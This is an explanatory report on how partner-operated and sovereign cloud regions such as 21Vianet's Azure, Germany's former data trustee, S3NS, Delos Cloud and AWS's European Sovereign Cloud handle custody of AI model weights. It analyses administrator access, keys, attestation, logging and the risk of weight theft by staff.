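# Partner-operated and sovereign cloud regions as custodians of AI model weights

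## What a partner-operated cloud region is and how model weights reach it

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area from which customers rent computing over a network. Usually one company writes the software, controls the buildings and employs the administrators, as Microsoft does for most of its Azure cloud. In a partner-operated region, a separate company, the operating partner, runs the region day to day with software from a technology vendor such as Microsoft or Google. 21Vianet operates Azure in China this way, and S3NS, Bleu and Delos Cloud are European examples. Many of these regions are marketed as sovereign clouds, meaning clouds under the legal and operational control of a given country or bloc, but a vendor can also sell a sovereign cloud that it runs itself.

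Customers mostly buy from such regions to keep their own data away from foreign companies and foreign courts. But when a region hosts a frontier AI model, the valuable weights belong to a foreign company, and the local operator is one of the parties who might take them.

### What a copy is worth

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. The trained weights can then be stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without the company that trained it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that anyone can download, modify and use weights that developers publish, strip out the safeguards, and keep a copy that the developer cannot recall. They expect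 stolen weights to bring similar risks, though thieves would target the most capable models. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft.

A large model's weights can be copied over a fast network link in under an hour. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. At one byte per parameter, that makes 2.8 terabytes, which would take about 37 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. The real file is smaller because Moonshot AI stores most of the weights in about four bits each. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI hardware, measured its download at 1,560.94 gigabytes, which would take about 21 minutes on the same link and fit on one 2-terabyte drive.

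Developers of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, so Kimi K3 seems a fair stand-in for a large closed model.

Running the copy is not much harder than moving it. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release post from vLLM, which makes a free program for serving models, includes a single command that starts Kimi K3 on eight NVIDIA B300 chips. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour and had a working service eleven minutes after starting the software.

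Kimi K3 is an easy case, since vLLM's engineers had adapted their program to it before the release. Someone who copied only the weights of a closed model would also need its architecture, which is the exact order and layout of the calculations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the architecture as a secret alongside the weights. But a region that serves the model has to hold both, so needing the architecture would probably be a bigger obstacle for an outside thief than for an insider.

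A developer can end access to its model over the network. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. An order like this would not stop a copy running on somebody else's machines.

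### Why developers send weights abroad

A developer could in principle keep every copy of the weights in its home country and serve users worldwide from there. One reason to place models closer to users is to cut network delay and allow real-time applications, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention. This looks like a weak reason for ordinary chat. The fastest rate that vLLM reports for a single user of Kimi K3 is 370 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes more than a second, and a round trip across the Atlantic adds about a tenth of a second. Shorter delays matter more for voice assistants and machine control.

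Data-residency rules matter more. OpenAI sells an option called inference residency, which processes a customer's content only on chips in the customer's region, and presents it as a way to meet internal policies or regulatory obligations. A January 2026 update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) lists the United States and Europe as available regions. Middle East AI News reports in *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* that the option now extends to the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's promise covers customer content, not weights, but chips in the UAE can only run a model whose weights they have in memory, so the weights must be there too.

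Governments are also customers. OpenAI announced a service for the German public sector, planned for launch in 2026, that would offer its models through Delos Cloud on Microsoft's technology. Government demand for such services has presumably grown since the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that nearly all states lack the means to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but that they could control inference (the running of a trained model). A government that wants a model Washington cannot switch off is asking for weights that the developer cannot withdraw either, which puts the buyer's interests in conflict with the seller's.

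Developers also deploy models where chips are available. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that training tends to happen in tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while inference has to spread over rented accelerators, shared data centers and distant sites.

### The path of a deployed copy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for getting weights into a data center that the developer does not trust, and NVIDIA describes a similar one for running closed models on customers' own hardware. In both, the developer first encrypts the weights and then sends them to storage in the region. The stored weights are useless without the key, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept weaker protection for them than for the running model. The key itself usually travels encrypted too, under a master key that stays inside a key-management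 system.

To start the model, a server in the region sets up a protected area of memory that the machine's operating system should not be able to read. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software loaded there, a step called attestation. The program in the protected area sends this statement to the key-management system with a fresh public key. The key-management system checks that the software is the approved version, unlocks the file's key, and encrypts it with the public key so that only this program can open it. The program then decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that run the model.

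At that point the weights have to be readable. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for inference at this scale. The weights also stay exposed, because they remain in the accelerators unchanged through millions of requests.

A region need not follow this design. Cohere, another model developer, warns in its *Security Model* that without confidential computing (the general name for such protected memory), the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory. Cohere is talking about customers' data, but the weights pass through the same memory. Confidential computing also doesn't seem to be routine yet. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed, and using confidential computing to protect weights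 and other key components came fourth in importance.

### The parties

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic has three parties: the model owner, the user who supplies the data, and a single "service provider" responsible for everything else. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* separates the company that runs the infrastructure from the company that supplies attestation and key release. A partner-operated region needs an even finer division, because more than one organisation fills the service provider's role.

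The model developer trained the model and owns the weights. The technology vendor wrote the cloud software, continues to update it, and knows it best. The operating partner employs the administrators who use that software every day. The facility owner, which may be a separate company, provides the building and the staff with physical access to the machines. The host state is the country where the region is located. It may have no staff on site, but its law binds everyone who works there, and it can sometimes order them to do things the developer never agreed to.

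Any organisation whose staff or systems could copy the weights, or enable someone else to, is a custodian of them. By this definition, bringing in an operating partner adds a custodian and does not necessarily remove one, because the vendor gives up daily administration but still writes the code.

### How staff can reach a copy

The control plane is the set of administrative systems through which staff manage machines, storage, keys and access rights. An administrator with access to it may be able to copy the disks of the server that runs the model, or change its security policy, without being able to log in to that server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat limits on logging in to machines and limits on the control plane as separate protections. Their example of restricted access is Nitro, a system Amazon designed to shut out its own operators entirely. Amazon runs its own cloud,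 so the example leaves open whether a partner running another company's software has anything equivalent.

Encryption keys are the next route to the weights, and the risk depends on where the keys are stored. The cloud's own key-management system is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, edit one policy to grant themselves decryption, and steal the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a compromised provider the same sort of danger. Keeping the keys on the developer's own machine outside the region removes that option, but the developer must then build a secure key system and connect it over an outside network. The developer can also create and hold the keys inside the protected memory itself, which is the safest option in theory but difficult to engineer. For especially risky models, their paper also suggests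 keeping the key system offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

A software update can expose the weights without anyone requesting access to them. Whoever builds the program that decrypts the weights could add a few lines of code that send them elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that when the service provider controls the build, the developer cannot be sure that the finished program matches the source code it inspected. They prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical. In a partner-operated region, the vendor typically writes the updates and the partner installs them, so people at both companies could use an update to extract the weights.

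Support sessions start when something breaks that the partner's own staff cannot repair. An engineer from the vendor connects, or tells a local administrator what to type. Operators commonly take two precautions. Just-in-time access covers one task and expires automatically after a limited period, and escorted access has a second person watch the engineer or do the typing. Neither helps much if the escort cannot follow what the engineer is doing. The tools are a problem too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that debugging features such as memory dumps, which an engineer will often want after a server crashes, can get around the protection on an accelerator.

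The people who install, repair and dispose of machines have physical access to them. If the design works, a stolen drive yields only encrypted weights, so tampering with a running server is a more serious worry. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a recommendation from the research organisation RAND that secure hardware for the models that most need protection should also resist physical attack.

### Four ways of dividing the work

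Companies have split these roles differently, and the label "sovereign" does not tell a buyer which split they are getting.

Under the separate-operator model, a local partner runs the whole region and the vendor supplies technology from outside. Microsoft, for example, describes Bleu and Delos Cloud as partner-operated national clouds on infrastructure that others own and operate independently. Microsoft is describing cloud services in general there and does not mention model weights.

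A data trustee has a narrower job. The vendor still runs its cloud, but the trustee, a local company, holds the keys and approves the vendor's access to customer data each time. T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, was the trustee for Microsoft's former German cloud.

A vendor may also set up a sovereign subsidiary, which it owns but staffs with local managers and employees. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is an example. The administrators work for a company that ultimately answers to the vendor, not for an independent one.

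Finally, one company may build a site and another run it. G42 is building Stargate UAE, the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are intended to operate it. This arrangement can bring the model developer closer to the machines than any of the others, but someone else controls the building.

### What to ask of a region

Since the labels settle so little, it is more useful to put the same questions to every region:

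- Who employs the administrators?
- Who approves access?
- Who holds the keys?
- Who records activity?
- Who reads the records?

The employer decides whom to hire and how to vet them, and its location largely determines which government can pressure its staff. Approval is a stronger safeguard when it comes from outside the team that wants access. If the partner's managers approve requests from the partner's own engineers, the developer may never learn of them. A developer that holds its own encryption keys can refuse to release them to a new server, but it cannot recover weights that someone has already copied out of memory.

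Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the key system to decrypt weights, so that illicit uses can come to light. This works only if someone with a reason to object reads the log, and that may be a different organisation from the one that keeps it. If an operating partner keeps flawless records of its own administrators but shows them to no one, the people under scrutiny also control the evidence. Even in an ordinary cloud, restrictions on operator access are difficult to verify from outside, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge, pointing to a third party's review of Amazon's Nitro. In a partner-operated region, a reviewer would have to examine both the vendor's design and how the partner's administrators use it.

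## Operating documents for 21Vianet's Azure and Germany's data trustee

Microsoft has twice put a local company between itself and its customers' data. In China, 21Vianet has run an entire copy of Azure since 2014. In Germany, in a service announced for 2016, a data trustee controlled access to customer data while Microsoft supplied the cloud. The main evidence on both services is the companies' own guides, contracts and help pages. These discuss customer data but never mention model weights, so any conclusions about weights are inferences.

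### How Azure in China is set up

Microsoft describes Azure in China as a physically separate instance of its cloud, which Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology operates independently. Shanghai Blue Cloud, which the documents call 21Vianet, is a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center. Customers sign contracts with 21Vianet. Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for companies moving to the Chinese cloud, refers to the data centers as 21Vianet's, which suggests that 21Vianet also owns the facilities.

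Microsoft's formal role is to license the technology. According to 21Vianet's *Azure China Marketplace Publisher Agreement*, the contract for companies that sell software through the region, Microsoft (China) and its affiliates license 21Vianet to use Azure technology to operate, sell and provide the service within China. It is harder to find out what Microsoft does beyond that. In *General Inquiries*, a list of customers' questions, 21Vianet answers one about Microsoft's role by praising the company's experience and technology, but doesn't name any task that Microsoft performs.

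The split exists because of Chinese telecom rules. A company selling cloud infrastructure or platforms in mainland China needs a telecom permit, and Microsoft explains that only locally registered companies with less than 50% foreign investment can apply for one. Yang writes in *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership*, a report for the news outlet Caixin, that a 2017 policy required cloud services to be operated by Chinese companies. Yang attributes part of China's restrictions on foreign providers to official sensitivity about information security. For anyone considering sending weights there, this means that if Microsoft became unhappy with how 21Vianet's administrators behaved, it could not take over their work itself and would have to find another Chinese company.

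Microsoft lists different service addresses in China for sign-in, storage, management and Key Vault, which stores encryption keys. Global Azure and Azure in China also keep separate user directories, so a customer's administrator on global Azure has no automatic rights in China. Customers can manage their Chinese servers from anywhere in the world, so a US model developer could rent machines there without posting staff to China. It would first need a legal entity in the mainland and, for the enterprise contract, a three-year commitment.

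Amazon has similar arrangements with two Chinese companies. Beijing Sinnet Technology runs its Beijing region, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) runs its Ningxia region, each with technology from an Amazon company. Sinnet discloses more than 21Vianet about the vendor's role. Its privacy policy states that it works closely with the Amazon companies, which it calls "Technical Providers", to operate the service, and that it may share personal information with them for support. Sinnet also hires other companies to deliver Amazon's hardware, so more people handle the machines. But the policy does not cover the content that customers store, so it does not establish who can access a hosted file. NWCD describes the same division between operator and technology provider.

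### Which AI models the Chinese region offers

No closed frontier model from a US developer appears in the region's catalogue. As of June 2026, 21Vianet's *Azure in China documentation* listed services for speech, translation, vision, language analysis, document reading, content safety and search, as well as Azure Machine Learning, where customers build and manage their own models. It didn't list OpenAI's models or Foundry, the service through which Microsoft sells access to them elsewhere. Microsoft's list of how services differ in China omits OpenAI's models too, though this is weaker evidence because that list covers only some products.

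Chinese companies nevertheless buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who say the Beijing-based social media company ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years. ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, and mostly used OpenAI models. By November 2026 it was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*.

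The Chinese catalogue has no OpenAI service, so these models presumably run in Microsoft's own regions outside mainland China, and ByteDance reaches them over the network. If so, Microsoft can serve very large Chinese demand without giving 21Vianet a copy of the weights. The catalogue gives no reason for the absence, which does not necessarily reflect a judgment about 21Vianet's security. US export policy, OpenAI's own rules or Chinese regulation of AI services could each keep the models out.

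21Vianet probably holds some less valuable weights. It offers speech recognition, speech translation and synthetic voices in three Chinese regions, presumably using Microsoft's own models. It says Azure Machine Learning is available in one of those regions, so it may hold customers' models too. Microsoft therefore seems willing to let a partner host at least some closed models. This is only modest evidence about frontier models, because losing a speech recognizer would hurt Microsoft much less than losing its best model would hurt OpenAI.

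### Who can get into the Chinese region

21Vianet operates the service, so it presumably employs most of the administrators, but subcontractors are also involved. The privacy section of Microsoft's playbook reproduces a promise to restrict access to customer data by "21Vianet personnel and subcontractors". The subcontractors' contracts require them to meet 21Vianet's privacy requirements. The playbook doesn't name the subcontractors or explain how the restriction works or how staff are vetted.

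Microsoft's engineers also take part in support. The playbook says that when a customer with an enterprise support plan reports a problem, a senior engineer of "the technology licensor", which is Microsoft, will reply. Yet its comparison of the two clouds says Microsoft has no access to customer data that 21Vianet hosts. Both statements could be true if the engineer only gives advice, or if a 21Vianet employee enters the engineer's commands, but the playbook doesn't describe either procedure.

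The data-protection page in 21Vianet's documentation gives a third account. In that account, Microsoft's operations and support staff have no access to customer data by default. When they need it for a support case, they get just-in-time access with only the privileges the task requires, under policies that Microsoft itself audits and vets. They have no accounts on customers' virtual machines. They sign in from secure consoles with more than one form of identification, using individual accounts in Microsoft's corporate directory.

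All of these limits apply to Microsoft's staff, and the page never mentions 21Vianet. Somebody probably reused text from global Azure without adapting it, because taken literally, the page would mean that Microsoft's corporate directory controls access to the key systems of a region that another company operates. The page also offers customers storage outside the country for disaster recovery, which is odd for a cloud whose data centers are all in mainland China.

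Either way, the controls on 21Vianet's own administrators remain undocumented. They may also have just-in-time access, individual accounts and a colleague who approves each request, or they may have standing access to everything. 21Vianet does publish a promise to use customers' stored data only to provide the service, which includes troubleshooting and improving the detection of threats such as malicious software. An administrator who copied a file of weights for a rival would break that promise, but 21Vianet does not say what would stop them or who would notice.

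### Keys and records in the Chinese region

21Vianet encrypts stored data by default, and customers can keep their own keys in Key Vault. But in China, Key Vault is part of the region that 21Vianet runs, and no document explains which employees administer it or whether they could change its policies. This gap is serious because Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack that involves editing such policies.

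A developer could try to close this gap by keeping the keys elsewhere and releasing them only to a protected area of memory. That would require attestation, and 21Vianet's product list has no entry for an attestation service or confidential computing, though suitable machines might be included in a broader category such as virtual machines. The list does include dedicated physical servers, but these isolate a customer only from other customers, not from the company that operates the server.

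21Vianet's data-protection page describes a policy of logging access requests and mentions extensive internal monitoring. It doesn't specify where the logs are stored, how long they are kept, or whether they include 21Vianet's own sessions. Customers can buy monitoring tools such as Azure Monitor for the machines they rent, but these are unlikely to reveal an administrator copying a disk through the underlying infrastructure.

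The documents also don't name anyone outside 21Vianet who reads the records. Outside auditors and an assessment body authorised by China's Ministry of Public Security examine the service, according to Microsoft. But periodically checking whether a logging system exists is a different job from reading last night's log and asking why an administrator opened a particular disk.

Some of the answers may be in private contracts. 21Vianet's *Legal Information* directs enterprise customers to a sales contact for their main agreement, and the licence between Microsoft and 21Vianet could contain detailed rules for administrators. A developer considering the region should ask to see both.

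The developer should also check whether the promises about customer data would cover its weights. If it rents servers and uploads the model itself, it is the customer, and the weights are presumably customer data. If Microsoft sells the model as an Azure service, as it does with OpenAI's models elsewhere, the customers are the people who send prompts. Their prompts would be customer data, but the weights would be part of the platform, so 21Vianet's published promises to its customers might not cover them.

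### How Germany's data trustee controlled access

Microsoft Cloud Germany used a narrower division of labour. As data trustee, T-Systems held the physical and logical keys that controlled access to customer data. Microsoft explained this arrangement in a blog post before the service opened.

The system assigned rights by role. A role covered a function, such as reading or owning, and an area, such as one server or a group of mailboxes. Microsoft's engineers had no role that opened customer data. A support case would go like this:

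1. A customer reports a fault that an engineer cannot fix without seeing customer data.
2. Microsoft asks T-Systems for access. It has to give a reason connected with running the service, a defined area and a defined period.
3. T-Systems decides. Microsoft has no way of granting itself the access.
4. The engineer works while T-Systems escorts the session and watches. The system logs the process in an area that Microsoft cannot reach.
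5. When the period ends, the access expires automatically.

This is much more specific than anything 21Vianet has published. It also combines precautions that would be weak alone. A time limit doesn't help much if the engineer can renew it, and a log is less useful if the engineer can edit it, but here a different company controlled both.

The same rules applied to physical access. T-Systems had to approve every visit to the data centers by Microsoft or its subcontractors, and accompanied the visitors throughout.

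Certificates were a less obvious route to the data. Azure's internal services encrypt their traffic to one another and use certificates to prove their identity. If Microsoft could issue certificates freely, it might create a false service that other services would trust and send data to. Microsoft therefore handed the issuing of certificates to an external certificate authority, which had to approve each new one. T-Systems' permission system would have been easier to get around without this step.

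Customer data stayed in two German regions, which exchanged it over a dedicated line leased from a German provider. Microsoft copied only one thing worldwide, a small index of customers' domain names used to direct people to the right cloud when they signed in. The index contained no passwords or user data.

The post doesn't cover software updates, which Microsoft wrote and which can reach data without an access request. T-Systems may have reviewed updates before they were installed, but reviewing the code of a whole cloud is a much bigger job than approving a support session. The post also doesn't explain whether T-Systems' escorts had the expertise to follow an engineer's work. Microsoft later drew criticism on this point for its use of escorts for US government systems.

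### Why Microsoft closed the German service

Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the German cloud in 2018 and closed it in October 2021. It said that customers' needs had shifted and that the cloud's isolation limited the flexibility and consistency it could offer. Microsoft opened ordinary Azure regions in Germany to replace the trustee service, and it runs these itself.

Microsoft's early description of the German cloud already showed the drawbacks of isolation. A company's domain could exist in either the German cloud or the global one, but not both, so a multinational with offices in Germany and abroad would have had to choose one or run two sets of accounts. Customer data also had no backup outside the two German regions. Azure in China has a related problem. Microsoft acknowledges that its features lag behind those of global Azure, though the gap is narrowing. Chinese law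 keeps that service separate despite this, whereas German customers could move to an ordinary region.

Microsoft did not cite a breach or a failure by T-Systems, so the closure is weak evidence of how well the trustee controlled access. It suggests that many customers were unwilling to give up features for this kind of protection once they had an alternative. Model developers might choose differently, because a single leak of weights is permanent and could harm them far more than a missing feature would.

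### Who watches the operator

Both arrangements were built to restrict Microsoft. That makes sense for their original purpose, because a German hospital or a Chinese bank might want a local operator to protect it from an American company, or from an American court that gives the company orders.

A developer sending weights abroad also needs protection from that operator, and the German design offers little. Microsoft's post describes no escort for T-Systems' own staff, no outside approval of their sessions, and no log of their actions that Microsoft could read. T-Systems held the physical and logical keys, and the post doesn't explain whether it could use them alone. If it could, T-Systems would have been able both to access the data and to control the record of that access. Keeping the log out of Microsoft's reach helped protect customers against Microsoft, but it also removes a way for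 a developer or vendor to check on the trustee.

The danger in Germany was probably smaller than the missing controls suggest. T-Systems mainly had to approve and supervise, so it may have needed few people with deep technical access. It also had a large business to lose if customers stopped trusting it. 21Vianet has a much wider role because it runs the Chinese service every day, and its administrators presumably need broad rights to keep the machines working. Microsoft also notes that 21Vianet can suspend customers who do not complete a filing with the public security authorities, so it already uses its control over hosted systems to enforce the host state's rules as well as to serve customers. 21Vianet therefore needs closer oversight than a trustee does, but its published controls are less extensive.

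The German mechanism could in principle work in reverse. The operator's engineers would have no default access to machines holding weights. To repair one, they would ask the developer for access, giving a reason, an area and a time limit. Someone from the developer would watch the session, and the log would go to a server the operator does not control. A stricter version would require both companies to approve every session and give each a copy of the log, so that a thief would need help from both companies.

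This would slow down repairs, and it would not stop someone with access to the building from physically handling a running server. Politics may be the larger obstacle, because a government that buys a sovereign cloud to prevent foreign interference is unlikely to want to ask an American developer for permission to fix it.

### What the companies' own descriptions can prove

Some of these documents are fairly trustworthy. 21Vianet and Microsoft would gain little by misstating who signs the customer's contract, and Yang's independent report gives the same division of roles, with Microsoft providing the software and 21Vianet running the service. Customers can check the separate addresses and the product catalogue. The admission that the Chinese service lacks features is also credible, because it makes the product less attractive.

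Statements about access are harder to rely on, because customers cannot see what an administrator does outside the machines they rent. The Chinese documents also contradict each other. According to one, Microsoft has no access to customer data, but another sets out the procedure Microsoft's staff follow to get access. Poor editing is a more likely cause than deceit, but a security page that has been left describing the wrong company's staff is not a reliable record of how the region works.

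21Vianet may monitor its administrators closely and keep the details private so as not to help attackers, but a developer shouldn't send weights on the strength of controls that nobody has described to it. Microsoft's account of the German trustee is clear and detailed, but Microsoft wrote it before the first customer arrived, so it is evidence of what the company planned. It doesn't show how often T-Systems refused a request, or whether its escorts ever stopped an engineer halfway through a session.

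## Operating documents for Europe's current sovereign clouds

European governments and regulated companies now have two ways to buy American cloud technology under a sovereign label. S3NS, Bleu and Delos Cloud are European companies that run cloud regions on Google or Microsoft software. Amazon and Microsoft also sell sovereign clouds that they run themselves, with staff in Europe. The companies have published a fair amount about protecting customers' data in these services, but almost nothing about model weights.

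### How S3NS handles Google's software

Thales, a French defence and technology group, controls S3NS and describes it as a joint venture with Google. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS employs nearly 200 people in France. Google supplies the software, including its analytics and AI components. S3NS operates the cloud and the data centers and decides who can access the data.

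Google doesn't seem to have administrators in the S3NS region. Victor Vuillard, S3NS's technical and security director, says that Google helped S3NS remove all dependencies on the rest of Google's systems. In December 2025 the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, granted the service its SecNumCloud qualification, whose many requirements cover where administrators are located and protection from non-European law.

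Google's updates remain a possible way in, so S3NS stops every one before it reaches customers:

1. Google releases an update. S3NS intercepts it and diverts it to a quarantine environment that contains no customer data.
2. Automated tools open each binary (a program in the form that a machine runs) and check it against a series of security criteria.
3. S3NS observes how the new version behaves and compares it with the previous one.
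4. S3NS decides whether to install the update in the production environment, which customers use.

Microsoft's account of the German data trustee left out software updates, so S3NS's checks on them are a real advance. But Google's updates change about five million components a year, or one every six seconds. S3NS has 200 employees, most of whom presumably have other jobs, so its staff can check only the changes that the tools flag.

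A malicious change could also get through the quarantine by staying dormant until it finds customer data, since the quarantine environment contains none. S3NS has access to Google's source code, which should help it find such changes. Thales doesn't say whether S3NS compiles that code itself to confirm that it matches the binaries Google sends, or how many updates S3NS has refused.

Two security operations centers, one at S3NS and one at Thales, watch the infrastructure for abnormal behaviour. The Thales center matters most for monitoring the operator itself, because an S3NS administrator who copied a disk might have to escape the notice of people outside S3NS. 21Vianet has not described any such outside monitoring. However, Thales controls S3NS, and it doesn't specify whether its team reviews administrators' sessions or mainly looks for intruders.

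### Bleu and Delos Cloud

The two clouds built on Microsoft's technology have disclosed less. The telecom company Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini founded Bleu to serve the French public sector and providers of critical or essential services, according to Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* (June 2025). Bleu was still seeking the SecNumCloud qualification in April 2026, according to E3 Magazine's *SAP's cloud for France* (2026). Neither source covers how many administrators Bleu has, whether its founders lend it staff, or whether it inspects Microsoft's updates the way S3NS inspects Google's.

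Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, serves the German public sector. According to Arvato Systems' *Delos Cloud and Bleu work more closely together* (2025), Delos provides the platform and takes legal and organisational responsibility for it, Microsoft supplies the technology, and Arvato operates it. Arvato also says that Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, has tested and approved the technology, but Arvato earns money from the project and its article gives no details of the tests.

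S3NS and Bleu therefore each have one known organisation with administrators, and Delos Cloud probably has two. These counts are minimums, because an engineer from Microsoft or Google who joined a difficult repair would add another organisation. The companies haven't published a support procedure that shows whether this happens.

Involving a second company could improve security if Delos approved and recorded everything that Arvato's engineers did. If staff at both companies have broad access, a thief could look for an accomplice at either one. Neither company has explained which arrangement is closer to how they work.

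Separation from Microsoft may also make these clouds worse at spotting outside attackers. Arvato points out that much of a cloud's security depends on regions automatically sharing information, so that an attack detected abroad prompts a response in Europe. It suggests that Bleu and Delos Cloud would gain most from their new partnership if they set up a similar exchange between themselves.

### The crisis agreements of November 2025

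Delos Cloud announced a partnership with Bleu and a separate agreement with Microsoft at a European summit on digital sovereignty on November 18, 2025, as described in SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft*. Delos and Bleu agreed to cooperate on technology and operations during large-scale crises in Europe. The agreement with Microsoft is meant to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe.

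According to Arvato's account of the Microsoft agreement, if a non-European government prohibited the use of American cloud technology, public bodies and regulated companies could move to Delos Cloud, which would receive the rights it needed to keep operating. Arvato doubts this would work at short notice because moving a whole administration's systems takes a long time, Delos Cloud offers only some of Microsoft's services, and the parties had not yet defined the practical terms.

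Neither summary mentions AI models, so it is unclear what would happen if Washington imposed such sanctions while OpenAI's models were running on Delos Cloud. Microsoft and Delos would have agreed in advance to keep the service running, but OpenAI might be ordered to withdraw its models. If the weights and the keys were both in Germany, OpenAI would have no technical way to comply.

A crisis could also give more people access. If Bleu's engineers came to help Delos Cloud, some might need accounts on its systems at a time when the developer had the least influence over who got them.

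### Amazon's European staff

Amazon runs the AWS European Sovereign Cloud through companies it owns rather than through a partner. It opened the cloud in January 2026, with the first data centers in the German state of Brandenburg. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a German parent company and three subsidiaries. One employs the operating staff, another owns and operates the infrastructure, and the third holds the certificates that identify the cloud's services.

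Only AWS employees who live and work in the EU control daily operations, including data center access and technical support. AWS is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens. The region also has its own accounts, and AWS says elsewhere that credentials don't carry over between separated groups of regions like this one, so an AWS administrator in Seattle shouldn't be able to log in with an ordinary company account.

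InfoQ (2026) cites an AWS engineer who deployed services to the new cloud and said on Hacker News that the technical isolation exists in practice. A forum comment from an employee is weak evidence, but it comes from someone who has worked with the finished system.

The separation is weaker in senior management, where both managing directors have other jobs at AWS. Stéphane Israël leads its digital sovereignty work worldwide, and Stefan Hoechbauer runs its sales in Germany and Central Europe. A five-member advisory board, with at least two members from outside Amazon, is supposed to provide accountability on matters such as access controls. The board's legal duty is to the sovereign cloud, not to its customers.

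For a model developer, the technical limits on staff access are more relevant than staff citizenship. All the region's rented servers use Nitro, and AWS says its operators have no technical way to reach customer data through Nitro or the AWS key-management service. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the Nitro design and found no mechanism that would let anyone at AWS reach a customer's content.

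But AWS says that operators can't access customer content only for "many" of its core services. It also promises that only operators in the EU can access this content, which would be unnecessary if no operator could. AWS probably blocks all operator access in some services and only restricts who the operators are in others. A developer would need to know which kind of service it was using before uploading anything valuable.

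AWS also claims that the cloud has no critical dependencies outside the EU. Heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud* reports that at the launch, BSI president Claudia Plattner said the agency still had to test whether the cloud would work with every connection to the United States cut. Customers had already been using it for about six weeks. Frontier's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) mentions an isolation exercise that AWS planned for October 24, 2026, but the result doesn't seem to be public. The exercise is mainly about keeping services running, but it could also help a model developer, because any forgotten connection is a possible way in for an attacker.

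### Microsoft's oversight of its own engineers

Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud is a set of extra controls on the European data centers that Microsoft already runs. Because it isn't a separate region, customers don't have to move anything.

The main control on staff is a scheme called Data Guardian. When Microsoft first described it in June 2025, the plan was for the company's own staff living in Europe to approve all remote access by Microsoft engineers to systems that hold European customers' data, and to watch each session live. A tamper-evident ledger, which shows signs of any later alteration, would log each session. An undated Microsoft product page lists the scheme as "coming soon".

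On October 20, 2026, Microsoft announced stronger oversight of the engineers' remote logins. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a European partner will oversee the logins and that a tool called Production Touch Ledger will keep the tamper-evident records. This looks like a partial return to the German data trustee, but T-Systems could refuse a request, and it is unclear whether the new partner can do so or only watch. Coverage is also incomplete so far, as Frontier describes a phased rollout that applies to "qualifying" remote access.

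According to Microsoft's technical documentation, eligible customers can register for Data Guardian logs. An eligible model developer might then see when Microsoft's engineers had accessed the systems holding its weights. This is the most promising detail for developers, and no other provider in this group has clearly offered it. However, Data Guardian covers only remote logins, so technicians with physical access to the servers would need separate supervision.

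Microsoft also made external key management generally available. Customers can keep their root encryption keys in hardware they own or leave them with a trusted third party, according to Singal's *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (2026). Frontier cautions that this works only for supported services. A developer that rented Azure servers and uploaded its own model might be able to use it to hold the root key itself. If Microsoft sold the model as an Azure service instead, the external key would belong to the customer, such as a bank or ministry, and protect only that customer's data.

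Other additions let customers run AI models in their own data centers. Azure Local is a version of Azure for those data centers, and Foundry Local runs the models on it. Stanciuc reports that Foundry Local can work fully offline and was due for general release at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2026. Each customer that installs a model this way becomes a custodian of its weights, and the customer's own IT staff are the administrators.

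That's harmless for models anyone can download. It would be a big step for a closed frontier model, because the developer couldn't check on a disconnected machine or withhold its key the next time it restarted.

### Which frontier models run there

There seems to be no public confirmation, as of early December 2026, that any of the three partner-operated clouds runs a closed frontier model.

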